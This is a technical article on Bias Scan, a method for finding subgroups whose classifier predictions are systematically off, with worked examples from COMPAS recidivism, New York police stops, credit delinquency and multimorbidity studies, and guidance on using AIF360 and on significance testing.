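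In a single step of Bias Scan, the number of score computations is proven to be linear in the number of values of the released attribute, as Ravishankar and colleagues explain. There is no comparable limit on the number of steps in a climb or the number of restarts needed to find the best subgroup. Each score computation also takes longer when the subgroup has more people. Descriptions of Bias Scan often say that it finds the most biased subgroup in linear time. Zhang and Neill say that it can "approximately identify" that subgroup in linear time, which is easy to misread as a limit on the whole search.

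The search still computes far fewer scores than enumerating every subgroup would. One pass, which releases each of the six COMPAS attributes once, requires at most 44 scores. If each climb made four passes, 500 climbs would require at most 88,000 scores, less than 1% of the roughly 12 million possible subgroups. For ten attributes of five values each, which would take 26 years to enumerate, one pass requires at most 90 scores.

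### The implementation in AI Fairness 360

Anyone can run the scan with AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's Python toolkit. Version 0.6.1, the latest on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, came out more than two years ago, on 8 April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page. The toolkit has an older interface and a newer one modelled on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. AIF360's *Getting Started* guide recommends the newer one and warns that results may differ slightly between the two.

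In the newer interface, the function is called `MDSS_bias_scan`, after the multi-dimensional subset scan it uses. The AIF360 documentation lists these main settings:

| Setting | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `X` | Table of attributes | Required |
| `y_true` | Observed outcomes | Required |
| `y_pred` | The model's predictions | None |
| `overpredicted` | Look for predictions that are too high | True |
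| `scoring` | Type of score | Bernoulli, for yes-or-no outcomes |
| `num_iters` | Number of iterations | 10 |
| `penalty` | Cost of a more complex subgroup | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The predictions are optional, but omitting them can mislead the user. The function then assumes a model that predicts the average outcome for everyone, or equal chances for each category when the outcome has several. It finds groups that differ from that baseline, so the results don't measure the real classifier's errors.

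AIF360's demonstration notebook, which introduces the method with Zhang and Neill's formulas, appears to make this mistake. It scans a model that classifies iris flowers into three species, removes a group it has found and scans again, but omits the predictions from the second call. The second scan returns a group of 89 flowers, none of them from the target species, with a score of about 36. The group would get almost exactly that score if the prediction for every flower were one third.

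The direction of the scan can also be misread, because "overpredicted" refers to whichever outcome the user has declared favourable. The notebook trains a simple model on the COMPAS data, treats the absence of a new arrest as the favourable outcome, and scans for predictions that are too high. The scan returns 147 defendants whose predicted rate of reoffending was 38% and whose actual rate was 54%. The model overestimated their chance of avoiding a new arrest, which means it underestimated their risk.

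The attributes have to be categorical, so the notebook sorts continuous ones such as body mass index into bands. It also reverses one-hot encoding, a common step in preparing data for machine learning that gives each value of an attribute such as age band its own yes-or-no column. It does this because scanning such columns may return meaningless groups, such as people with two races. One-hot encoding also turns an attribute with six values into six attributes with two values each, so the scan can no longer choose among the six values in one exact step. It has to settle the columns one by one, which unnecessarily exposes the search to the weakness of coordinate ascent.

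The default of 10 iterations is low; Boxer and colleagues used 500 when they audited COMPAS with a variant of the scan. AIF360's *tutorial bias advertising* notebook runs only one, which is fine for a demonstration but a poor model for an audit. In the procedure that Boxer and colleagues describe, a single iteration would be one climb from the whole population, with no random restarts.

Extra restarts add little time to a single scan. Boxer and colleagues report that 150 iterations on the COMPAS data took about 90 seconds, so 500 would take around five minutes. The significance test takes much longer because it repeats the scan on many simulated data sets. With a thousand data sets at 150 iterations each, it would take about 25 hours on one processor, though the auditor could divide the work among several.

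A safeguard that takes less computation is to compare the scan's result with groups the auditor chooses. The AIF360 function `mdss_bias_score` computes the score of a chosen subgroup without searching. An auditor can use it to score women, young men or any other group of interest, with the same direction and penalty as in the scan. If one of these groups scores higher than the subgroup the scan returned, the search has missed the highest-scoring subgroup and needs more restarts.

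## How chance findings are ruled out, and how much bias is detectable

The worst of many subgroups looks biased even when every prediction is right, so an auditor has to know how high a score chance alone can produce.

A single subgroup chosen in advance rarely gets a high score by chance. If the predictions are right, the probability that it scores *x* or more is at most $e^{-x}$. This follows from Chernoff's bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent outcomes falls far from its expected value. The earlier group of 100 people, with 25 outcomes where the classifier predicted 40, scored 4.99. For that score, the bound is 0.7% and the exact probability is about one in 800.

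The scan, however, chooses among very many subgroups. Adding up the bound over all *N* of them shows that the chance of any reaching *x* is at most $N e^{-x}$. This is 5% when

$$x = \log\frac{N}{0.05}$$

or 16.7 for the 923,521 subgroups that four attributes of five values form. An auditor can safely treat a higher score as more than luck. But the threshold is stricter than necessary, because many subgroups contain nearly the same people and the sum counts the same lucky streak again and again.

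### The bootstrap test

Zhang and Neill find a more accurate threshold by simulation. They use a parametric bootstrap, which draws artificial data from a model, and the model here is the classifier itself:

1. Scan the real data and record the highest score.
2. Draw a new outcome for each person, using the predicted probability. Someone with a predicted risk of 40% has the outcome in about 40% of the simulations. Leave all attributes and predictions as they are.
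3. Run the full search on the simulated outcomes and record the highest score, whichever subgroup it belongs to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the simulated scores that are at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by the number of simulations plus one. The result is the p-value.

The simulated outcomes are drawn from the predicted probabilities, so every predicted probability is correct for the simulated data. If 34 of the 999 simulated scores match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 35/1,000, or 0.035.

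The test compares maxima because the real score is itself a maximum. If the classifier is right, the real data are one more draw from the same process, and their best score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. It lands in the top 50 only 5% of the time, however many subgroups the scan searched. Comparing the real score with the same subgroup's score in each simulation would make almost any winner seem significant. That subgroup would usually have an ordinary score in the simulations, because a different one would score highest by chance each time.

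This comparison also accounts for overlap between subgroups, because they overlap in the same way in the simulations. It remains valid even if the search sometimes misses the best subgroup, provided that the simulated data go through the same search, with the same penalty and direction. If an auditor uses 500 restarts on the real data but only 10 on each simulation, the search has more chances to find a high score in the real data, which could make a chance finding look significant.

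Scanning in both directions means running two tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is close to 10%, so a cautious auditor would require a p-value below 0.025 from each. In their COMPAS analysis, Zhang and Neill used a penalty to simplify the subgroups. Their finding of underestimated young men (p < 0.005) would meet this threshold, but their finding of overestimated women with misdemeanor charges (p = 0.035) would not.

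The simulation also draws each person's outcome independently. If police arrest several people in the same raid, real outcomes cluster more than simulated ones, and the test will produce too many false alarms.

*Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic* (Almeida, Duarte and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to reduce simulation time in disease mapping. Analysts run only 100 simulations and fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve for maxima, to the mean and variance of the best scores. For circular disease clusters, this is as accurate as 10,000 simulations without the curve. It would cut the 25 hours estimated earlier for COMPAS to two and a half, but an auditor would first have to check that the curve fits the scores from Bias Scan.

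The AIF360 function has no setting for a significance test, so users have to write the simulation loop themselves. One of the toolkit's notebooks omits this loop but still describes its results as significant. The notebook scans predictions for 1,584 COMPAS defendants. One of the subgroups it returns is 169 non-white women, who had a predicted risk of 44% and a reoffending rate of 33%. Their score is 3.3 after the penalty and roughly 4.3 before it. A subgroup chosen in advance would score that high by chance about one time in 600, but the scan could have returned any of 1,323 subgroups.

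### What a significant result means

A low p-value is evidence that some of the predictions are wrong. It is much weaker evidence about exactly whose predictions are wrong.

The four districts from the previous section show the difference. Each has 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%. Suppose the classifier is wrong only about district A, where 20 people have the outcome. District A alone scores 9.15, and with only 15 possible subgroups, a score that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. But the scan will also add any other district that happens to have 31 or fewer outcomes. Each has about a 4% chance of that, so the chance that at least one of the three is added is about 11%. With twenty such districts it would be more than half, and a district of only ten people would be added about one time in six. The p-value would stay low in all these cases because of district A.

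McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, make the same distinction for their scan of treatment effects. They show that the scan can control the false alarm rate, but they need separate conditions to guarantee that it identifies exactly the affected subgroup.

One way to check the boundaries is to see whether they survive small changes in the data. In *Nonparametric intensity bounds for the delineation of spatial clusters*, Oliveira, Duczmal and colleagues (2011) draw a new random number of cases for each area, centred on the observed number, and scan each resulting map. Unlike the simulations in the significance test, these keep the observed pattern. They rate an area as more important if it belongs to high-scoring clusters on the new maps. In a test with an artificial L-shaped cluster, the ordinary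 scan found a circle around the corner, but the new maps together showed the rough shape of the L. An auditor could likewise resample the people in a data set, repeat the scan and count how often each attribute value appears in the result. If "women" appears in nearly every run and a COMPAS score of 3 in half of them, only the first condition deserves much trust.

The size of the subgroup affects how to read a borderline p-value. Almeida and colleagues simulated a million maps without real clusters for each of two regions: 34 municipalities around Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and 245 counties in the north-eastern United States. The best cluster was usually very small, so small clusters largely determined the significance threshold. When the best cluster was small, it passed the 5% threshold only 3% to 4% of the time, while large ones passed more than 5% of the time. Almeida and colleagues therefore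 compare a cluster only with simulated ones of the same size. Bias Scan may have the same problem, since its test also pools subgroups of every size.

### Confirmation on held-out data

An auditor with enough data can split it randomly in half, scan one half, and then test the top-scoring subgroup on the other. This test covers only one subgroup, so a score of about 1.35 is significant at the 5% level. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the gap, since the scan did not use it to choose the subgroup.

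The gap between a selected subgroup's predicted and observed rates usually shrinks in new data. Suppose twenty groups of 100 people all have a predicted and true risk of 40%. The group with the fewest outcomes will have a rate of around 31%, nine points below the prediction, but its rate in new data will be about 40%. If one group had a true risk of 20%, it would almost always have the lowest rate, and its gap would hardly change in new data. Prates, Kulldorff and Assunção (2014), in *Relative risk estimates from spatial and space-time scan statistics*, found this pattern in disease clusters. The purely spatial scan overstates the risk in clusters that it has little power to detect, but the overstatement is negligible when its power is medium or high.

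Zhang and Neill tested the significant subgroups on a held-out half of the data in several data sets. The subgroups were still biased in the same direction, but by less. In the COMPAS data, they found that women with misdemeanor charges had a predicted risk of 38% and an observed rate of 21%. This finding only just reached significance, so the true gap is probably below 17 percentage points.

An audit needs to scan data that the classifier was not trained on, whether or not it also sets data aside to confirm its findings. A classifier partly fits the chance outcomes in its training data, which can hide errors it would make about new people. Yet AIF360's documentation describes the data to scan as the data the model was trained on, and the notebook in which a scan found 147 underestimated defendants also scans its training data.

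Splitting the audit data makes a real bias harder to detect, because halving the number of people roughly halves the bias's score. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, avoid the split by calculating confidence bounds for many groups at once. They repeatedly resample the audit data, measure how far each group's estimated gap moves, and record the largest movement after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these maxima determines how wide the bounds must be for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence. An auditor can then pick out the worst-looking group and still trust its bound. Unlike a p-value, the bounds also indicate how large a gap is.

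However, their procedure needs a list of groups to check. Their COMPAS audit covers 58 combinations of race, sex and age, compared with the 12 million subgroups in Zhang and Neill's scan. The bounds are also loose for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns about the statistical uncertainty of very small subgroups and proposes reporting confidence intervals for them.

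### The smallest bias that is sure to show

Ravishankar and colleagues calculate how strong a bias must be for the test to detect it. As described earlier, they suppose that the training data inflate the odds in one rectangular subgroup by a factor of Δ, while the audit data are unbiased. Their theorems rest on four assumptions:

- With enough training data, the classifier learns the probabilities in those data exactly.
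- The training data cover every attribute profile in the audit data, a profile being one complete combination of values.
- No profile has a true probability of exactly 0 or 1.
- The number of distinct profiles in the audit data, *M*, is large enough for a normal approximation (above about 30) and does not grow with the number of people.

Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier exceeds the following score with a probability of at most α:

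$$h = 0.202\,M + 0.523\,z\sqrt{M}$$

Here *z* is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, or 1.645 for a 5% level.

To prove this, they replace the best rectangular subgroup with the best set of profiles of any shape, whose score is at least as high. For a fixed *q*, that set contains every profile with a positive contribution. When a profile has many people and the predictions are right, its contribution is close to

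$$-t\,u - \frac{t^2}{2}, \qquad t = (1-q)\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

where *n* is the number of people, *p* their predicted risk, and *u* the excess of observed over predicted outcomes, in standard deviations. Luck makes *u* negative for about half of the profiles, and the set collects those where it is negative enough. If profiles with negative contributions count as zero, the average contribution is never above 0.202 and its standard deviation never above 0.523, whatever the value of *t*. Adding up *M* profiles gives *h*.

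For 100 profiles at the 5% level, the threshold *h* is 20.2 + 8.6 = 28.8. A group with a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 25% gains about 0.05 points per person, so it needs about 580 people to reach the threshold.

This number is an upper bound, and how loose it is depends on the attributes. If the 100 profiles are the values of a single attribute, such as 100 postal districts, every set of them is a valid subgroup and the bound is about right. The best score from perfect predictions can then average 20. If they come from two attributes of ten values, there are about 10³⁰ sets of profiles but only about a million rectangular subgroups. The simple threshold from the start of this section, log(*N*/0.05), is then much lower. The table compares the two for attributes of ten values each, with the number of people needed to detect the same 15-point gap:

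| Attributes | Profiles *M* | Threshold *h* | People needed | log(*N*/0.05) | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 28.8 | 580 | 16.9 | 340 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 229 | 4,600 | 23.8 | 480 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2,106 | 42,200 | 30.7 | 620 |

The threshold *h* grows with the number of profiles, which multiplies with each new attribute, while the logarithm of the number of subgroups grows by only about seven per attribute. An auditor who relied on *h* would conclude that scanning four such attributes requires tens of thousands of people in the affected group, when several hundred are enough.

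The bootstrap threshold can be lower still. For Zhang and Neill's COMPAS scan, *h* would be 323 if all 1,440 possible profiles occurred in the data, and the logarithmic threshold is 19.3, but the women's score of 16.0 was significant in their bootstrap test. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that detection is possible than for planning an audit.

### Why more data reveal smaller biases

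Since *h* depends on the number of profiles and not on the number of people, a real bias eventually exceeds it. With a true risk of *p*, each person in the affected subgroup adds on average

$$\log(1-p+\Delta p) - p\log\Delta$$

to the score, which is positive whenever Δ is above 1. Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that the test has full power in the limit. As the training and audit data grow, the probability of detecting any such bias approaches 100%. This applies to the highest score that exists, which a search that improves one attribute at a time may fail to find.

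For a subgroup of fixed size, they also derive the smallest Δ that is sure to exceed the threshold once the training data are large enough. With 100 profiles, a true risk of 40% and outcomes that match it exactly, their formula gives these values:

| People in the subgroup | Smallest detectable Δ | Predicted risk at that Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 76% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 52% |
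| 10,000 | 1.17 | 44% |
| 100,000 | 1.05 | 41% |

These values are cautious because they rely on *h*. But some groups are too small for any bias to be detected. In a scan for overestimation, a group scores highest if nobody in it has the outcome. With a predicted risk of 40%, each person then adds 0.51, so the group needs 57 people to reach 28.8, or 33 to reach the lower threshold of 16.9. With a predicted risk of 5%, it needs 562 people or 329, respectively. Even with a better search, an audit of a rare outcome can therefore miss a small group whose true risk is zero.

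In very large data sets, by contrast, even tiny biases can be significant. With about 2.4 million people in the affected group, a Δ of 1.01 exceeds the threshold, though it raises a prediction of 40% only to 40.2%. Hardly any classifier is that accurate, so a significant result from millions of records is unsurprising.

### Testing the theory on COMPAS

Ravishankar and colleagues tested their results by adding a known bias to real data. They used a version of the COMPAS data with 7,214 defendants and trained their own classifiers to predict new arrests from sex, race, type of charge, number of prior offences and whether the person was under 25. In each trial they used 80% of the defendants for training and 20% for testing. They then resampled one subgroup in the training data so that people with a new arrest were Δ times as likely to be drawn as people without one.

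The affected subgroup was either all women (a marginal bias) or white women (an intersectional one). Δ ran from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25. For each combination they ran 100 trials with logistic regression and 100 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. To measure how well the scan recovered the affected subgroup, they divided the number of people in both that subgroup and the one the scan found by the number in either.

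When the bias affected all women, both classifiers produced scores close to those the theory predicts, and for logistic regression the overlap was close to 1 once Δ passed the detectable minimum. The random forest also learned the bias against white women, and the overlap reached about 0.9. The subgroup's exact boundaries were harder to recover because there were fewer white women in the test data.

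For white women, logistic regression produced scores far below the theoretical values, and the overlap levelled off at around 0.4 even when Δ was large. The classifier violated the first assumption because it could not represent the bias in its training data. Logistic regression without interaction terms adds one number to the log-odds of every woman and another to the log-odds of every white person. It cannot raise the prediction for white women alone, so it raised the predictions for all women and all white people by smaller amounts.

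An invented example with 1,000 people shows the effect. Everyone has a true risk of 40%, but the training data quadruple the odds for white women:

| Group | People | Rate in training data | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 80 | 73% | 58% |
| Other women | 115 | 40% | 51% |
| White men | 260 | 40% | 45% |
| Other men | 545 | 40% | 38% |

In an audit of 1,000 people with unbiased outcomes, white women would score 5.0 and all women would score 7.1, so the scan would return all women. The overlap with the affected subgroup would be 80/195, or 0.41.

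The scan's result is correct here, since the classifier does overestimate the risk of all women, but it would be wrong to infer that the training data are biased against all women. The same misfit makes the model underestimate the risk of the other men, although nothing was wrong with their data. When Ravishankar and colleagues added a term for white women to the logistic regression, the scores again matched the theory almost perfectly.

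### Testing the theory on police stops

In a second experiment, Ravishankar and colleagues used a bias they had not created. They took 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of weapon possession, and used each stop's circumstances to estimate the probability of finding a weapon. They treated stops with a probability of at least 10% as justified. These were 4.8% of all stops but accounted for 46% of the weapons found. People who were neither black nor Hispanic made up 23% of those stopped in this group, compared with 9% in all stops.

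They then trained a random forest to predict whether a stopped person was black, using borough, sex and age. The test data contained only the justified stops, while the training data also included a varying share of the other stops. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the odds that a stopped person in the detected subgroup was black rose to 2.7 times their original level. The scan found the same subgroup at every share above zero: people under 70 in every borough except the Bronx. Its scores were consistently about 16% below the theoretical ones, probably because the real bias varied within the subgroup, while the theory assumes a single Δ.

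This experiment is better evidence for the score formula than for the scan's ability to find the right subgroup. The true subgroup was unknown, so Ravishankar and colleagues assumed it was the one the scan had found in the most biased data.

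## What the scan found in simulated, recidivism and credit data

It is easiest to judge whether a scan finds the right subgroup when the researcher has planted the bias. In the paper that introduced Bias Scan, Zhang and Neill tested the method this way on simulated data, then used it to scan the COMPAS recidivism data and a model of credit delinquency.

### Simulated bias: Bias Scan against lasso

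The simulated people had four attributes, each with six evenly distributed values. Each value raised or lowered the log-odds of the outcome by a random amount. Zhang and Neill then added 1.5 to the log-odds of 100 people, which multiplies their odds by about 4.5 and raises a 40% risk to 75%. In some simulations, all 100 people shared one interaction, meaning a particular combination of values on two, three or four attributes. In others, the 100 people were spread over several interactions.

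The competing method was lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the size of every coefficient and so sets most to zero. It modeled the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, with a separate term for each interaction. Four attributes with six values each give 2,400 terms, counting single values and combinations of up to four. A term with a non-zero coefficient marks a group whose predictions look wrong.

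Lasso did better when the bias was in a single two- or three-way interaction. Bias Scan did better when the bias was spread across related interactions, detecting it in about 60% of simulations, compared with about 25% for lasso. With eight three-way interactions, Bias Scan found about 75% of the affected group (recall), and about 80% of what it found was affected (precision). For lasso, recall was about 35% and precision about 45%.

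A rough calculation shows why. Suppose everyone affected has a predicted risk of 40% and a true risk of 75%. Each person then adds about 0.25 to the score on average, so 100 people together provide about 25 points of evidence. If they are split evenly over eight interactions, each interaction provides only about 3. Under the simple threshold log(*N*/0.05), a method that tests 2,400 terms needs 10.8 points for a finding, and one that searches all 15.8 million rectangular subgroups needs 19.6. Lasso has no explicit threshold like this, but its penalty has a similar effect.

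If all 100 people are in a single interaction, the evidence exceeds both thresholds, and it exceeds lasso's by more because lasso searches fewer possibilities. Eight interactions with 3 points each are too weak to detect individually. But if they combine two values on each of three attributes, they form one rectangular subgroup, and the scan can count all 25 points together. Lasso could use the broader two-way terms instead, but only a third of the people in each would be affected, which would reduce the evidence for each term to about 2 points.

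Other regressions can group terms too. Zhang and Neill explain that stepwise regression adds or omits a four-way interaction as a whole, which is too coarse when only a few of its combinations of values are biased. Group lasso can keep or drop related terms together, but the user has to specify the groups beforehand.

In the first version of the paper (2016), lasso detected the bias more often than the scan did. But its false positive rate was 58%, against 4% for the scan, so a detection by lasso was weak evidence of bias. Zhang and Neill had chosen lasso's penalty by cross-validation, which selects the value that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fitting. A penalty chosen this way can easily let in terms that reflect only noise.

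The simulation also suits Bias Scan. The planted bias multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the scan's alternative hypothesis assumes, and related interactions fit its rectangular subgroups. The results show that pooling works under these conditions, but they are weaker evidence about biases that vary from person to person or affect scattered combinations.

### COMPAS: prior offences come first

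For the COMPAS data, Zhang and Neill first fitted a logistic regression with a separate term for each score, so that each defendant's prediction was the reoffending rate among defendants with the same score. The first scans, one in each direction, found two highly significant groups (both p < 0.005), and the number of prior offences alone defined them:

| Prior offences | Defendants | Predicted | Observed |
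|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,085 | 38% | 29% |
| 1 to 5 | 2,872 | 45% | 46% |
| More than 5 | 1,215 | 60% | 72% |

The middle row is the totals minus the two groups. Its predictions are about right, so the errors are at the two ends.

An auditor who checked only prior offences would have found both biases without searching over intersections. But the dispute about COMPAS had focused on race, and Zhang and Neill had not seen these biases reported elsewhere. When they added the three bands of prior offences to the regression, the odds of reoffending were about 3.2 times as high for defendants with more than five priors as for defendants with no priors and the same COMPAS score. COMPAS may give too little weight to criminal history, or its ten scores may be too coarse to capture that information. Zhang and Neill could not tell which, because they did not have the tool's original inputs.

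### Young men and women with misdemeanor charges

The refitted model removed the bias by prior offences, and new scans then found the intersectional groups mentioned earlier. The 2016 version had no complexity penalty, while the 2017 revision did:

| Direction | Penalty | Definition | Defendants | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated | No | Men aged 25 or under, five racial categories, seven COMPAS scores | 531 | 45% | 61% |
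| Underestimated | Yes | Men aged 25 or under | 1,101 | 50% | 60% |
| Overestimated | No | Women with misdemeanor charges, three racial categories, up to five priors, five COMPAS scores | 169 | 37% | 17% |
| Overestimated | Yes | Women with misdemeanor charges, five COMPAS scores | 202 | 38% | 21% |

For the young men, the penalty produced a group that is easy to understand and twice as large, with a smaller gap. The figures imply that the 570 men the shorter definition adds were also underestimated, but by only about four points. "Young men" therefore fairly describes where the bias lies, although the bias is uneven within the group.

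The penalty helped less with the subgroup of women. It removed the conditions on race and prior offences, which added 33 women who had about as many new arrests as the model predicted, but it did not remove the list of COMPAS scores.

The finding about young men also holds up better than the finding about women when the definitions are simplified. Zhang and Neill tested each group again after dropping one condition at a time from its 2016 definition. The group of young men remained significant without the condition on race, on COMPAS score or even on sex, and lost its significance only without the age limit. The group of women stopped being significant without the condition on sex (p = 0.99), on the type of charge (p = 0.77) or on the COMPAS scores (p = 0.88). A real intersectional bias could produce this result, because it exists only where several conditions meet. A chance finding could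 also produce it, because each selected condition removes some of the people who don't fit the pattern.

The result for women depends heavily on what an auditor had reason to suspect. Without the list of COMPAS scores, the 2016 group scored 9.0. If an auditor had chosen that group in advance, a score that high would arise by chance less than once in 8,000 times, but it is unremarkable as the highest score among about 12 million subgroups.

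Other evidence suggests that COMPAS may overestimate risk for women in general. ProPublica had found that women rated high-risk reoffended less than men with the same rating. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a man is usually more likely to commit another violent crime than a woman with a comparable record, so a score that ignores sex can systematically overestimate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports that COMPAS misclassifies women mostly when it gives them high scores and men mostly when it gives them low ones, but it uses the same Broward County data, so it is not independent evidence.

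None of this work singles out women with misdemeanor charges, let alone those with a score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. It is plausible that COMPAS overestimates the risk of reoffending for women facing minor charges, but the list of scores is probably mostly noise. The p-value of 0.035 is borderline and does not settle whether the pattern is real. A better test would check women with misdemeanor charges at every score, using defendants from another county or period and no subset search.

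### Correcting the model

Zhang and Neill also used the scan to improve predictions by adding each detected subgroup to the regression as a new term. They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, so lower is better. The model with only COMPAS scores had an AIC of 7,655. Adding prior offences lowered it to 7,469, and adding the two intersectional groups of 2016 lowered it to 7,374. Simpler definitions of the two groups fit almost as well, with an AIC of 7,378. After the correction, the scan found no further significant bias.

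Ordinary stepwise regression reached an AIC of 7,381, only slightly worse. The comparison also favours the scan, because AIC counts each subgroup as one parameter and does not adjust for the millions of subgroups the scan chose it from. A single attribute, prior offences, accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement.

### An error in the COMPAS data

All these rates come from a file with a serious error, described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). ProPublica collected criminal records until the end of March 2016, so it could follow defendants for two years only if they were scored by 1 April 2014. It dropped defendants scored later who had not reoffended but kept those who had. The full file of 7,214 defendants therefore includes 998 scored after the cutoff, all of them reoffenders. Without them, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

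The 6,172 defendants in the scan come from the same file, and their reoffending rate of 45.5% appears to be inflated in the same way. But the error probably distorts the scan's findings less than it distorts the rates. The extra people raise the number of reoffenders by 44%. If they are spread evenly, they multiply every group's odds by 1.44, and a regression fitted to the inflated data raises its predictions to match, so the factor *q* for each subgroup stays the same.

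Barenstein's tables suggest that the extra reoffenders are spread fairly evenly. Among them, 62% had a medium or high COMPAS score, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. They make up about 30% of the black reoffenders and a third of the white ones. If they are spread as evenly across sex, age and type of charge, the corrected figures for young men would be a predicted risk of about 41% and an observed rate of 51%, instead of 50% and 60%. For the women, they would be about 30% and 16%, instead of 38% and 21%. Both biases would keep the same direction, but the published rates are not a reliable measure of the real risk of a new arrest in Broward County.

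### Credit: errors among the riskiest accounts

The credit experiment concerns delinquency, in which a borrower falls behind on payments. The scan found 825 accounts with an average predicted risk of 90%, of which only 79% became delinquent, so the model predicted about 90 delinquencies too many. An 11-point error this near the top of the scale is large in odds, even though it looks similar to the errors in the COMPAS data. The predicted odds are 9 and the observed odds about 3.8, which gives a *q* of about 0.42. About one in five borrowers kept up with payments, twice the predicted share.

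Zhang and Neill found that this bias affects which accounts rank among the riskiest 1%. Multiplying the odds for every account in the subgroup by 0.42 keeps their order within the subgroup but lowers them relative to all other accounts. For example, an account with a predicted risk of 95% drops to 89%, behind an account outside the subgroup that stays at 90%. A lender that reviews or restricts only its riskiest 1% of accounts would therefore select different accounts after the correction, even if the model's average accuracy hardly changed.

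### Applications in health and education

Most later applications in health and education use the scan to find groups in which an outcome is unusually common or rare, rather than to find errors in a classifier. To do this, researchers replace the individual predictions with the average rate in the whole population. Several of these studies come from IBM Research Africa, where one of the researchers, Skyler Speakman, helped develop the additive property behind the search. The studies test the scan on new data, but the researchers are not wholly separate from those who developed it.

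In *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets*, Mulang', Ogallo and colleagues (2021) scanned insurance records of 337,078 Americans with osteoarthritis of the knee, about 4% of whom had joint replacement surgery. The group with the strongest evidence of a high surgery rate was patients aged 55 to 64, in three of the regions, with one of several employment statuses. These included full-time work, early retirement and long-term disability, which have little in common. Such a mixture is likely because the score they describe has no complexity penalty. They therefore proposed a further step, which replaces the group's attribute values with values from outside it to find the smallest change that makes the result ordinary.

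*Beyond Protected Attributes* compares several methods for finding such groups and includes a data set on students' course results. Students with a high course load who did not come from the richest tenth of UK regions were 2.3 times as likely to fail or withdraw. A search limited to sex and disability could have missed this pattern, which involves neither attribute.

The most informative health study tested its subgroups on a second population. Oshingbesan, Kamp and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-population identification of multimorbidity in sub-Saharan African populations*, studied people aged 40 to 60 in Nairobi, Kenya, and Agincourt, South Africa. They defined multimorbidity as having at least two of four conditions: hypertension, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and cardiovascular disease. Multimorbidity affected 9.7% of the 1,777 people in Nairobi and 16.4% of the 1,377 in Agincourt.

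Varying the complexity penalty produced subgroup definitions with two to four conditions. In Nairobi, the simplest high-risk group was women aged 54 or over, of whom 29.5% were multimorbid. With a weaker penalty, the scan returned people with a thick neck artery wall, raised triglycerides (a blood fat) and a high waist-to-hip ratio, of whom 33.1% were multimorbid. Only 28 people belonged to both groups, so an analyst who reported only the top-scoring group at one penalty would have missed most of the people in the other.

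Oshingbesan and colleagues then applied each definition from one site to the other. These are four of the ten results, as the odds of multimorbidity inside the group divided by the odds outside it:

| Found in | Definition | Odds ratio there | Odds ratio at the other site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | Women aged 54 or over | 4.91 | 2.13 |
| Nairobi | Thick artery wall, raised triglycerides, high waist-to-hip ratio | 5.82 | 3.23 |
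| Agincourt | Aged 53 or over, waist of at least 95 cm | 3.57 | 4.19 |
| Agincourt | Visceral fat above a threshold, waist of at most 78 cm, low waist-to-hip ratio | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Nine of the ten groups still differed from the rest of the population at the other site, in the same direction and with a 95% confidence interval that excluded 1. Testing at another site is harder to pass than testing on a held-out half of one data set, because a different population has different habits, health care and disease rates. It is also more informative here than the p-values, which were 0.01 for every group, the lowest value Oshingbesan and colleagues could have obtained with only 100 simulated data sets.

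The exception was the last group in the table. In Agincourt it contained about 116 people and only one case of multimorbidity, where the average rate would give 19. Oshingbesan and colleagues suggest that local health factors or peculiarities of the data may explain the failure. Selection probably contributed, since a scan for low rates favours groups whose rates are low partly by chance. The definition was also odd, because it requires people in a low-risk group to have at least a certain amount of visceral fat. A condition that makes so little sense, like the list of COMPAS scores, is a good reason to test a finding on new data before acting on it.

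## Why greedy search misses intersectional disparities

A greedy search takes the best immediate step and never accepts a step without gain. It can find the younger women in the earlier example because women as a whole and young people as a whole each show part of the bias. Other disparities don't show up in any single attribute, so no first step offers a gain. The standard way of fitting a logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, produces such disparities, so they need not be quirks of the data.

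### Four groups whose errors cancel

Suppose a lender has records on 4,000 borrowers, some self-employed and some new customers, with 1,000 people in each of the four combinations. Among self-employed new customers, 70% fall behind on their loans, compared with 30% in each of the other three groups.

The lender fits a logistic regression with one term per attribute. The model starts from baseline odds, multiplies them by one factor for self-employed people and by another for new customers, and has no separate factor for people who are both. It therefore has three numbers with which to match four rates, and the best fit is this:

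| Group | Observed | Predicted | Observed minus predicted cases | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 20.9% | +91 | 1.62 | 22.8 |
| Self-employed only | 30% | 39.1% | −91 | 0.67 | 18.0 |
| New customer only | 30% | 39.1% | −91 | 0.67 | 18.0 |
| Both | 70% | 60.9% | +91 | 1.50 | 18.0 |

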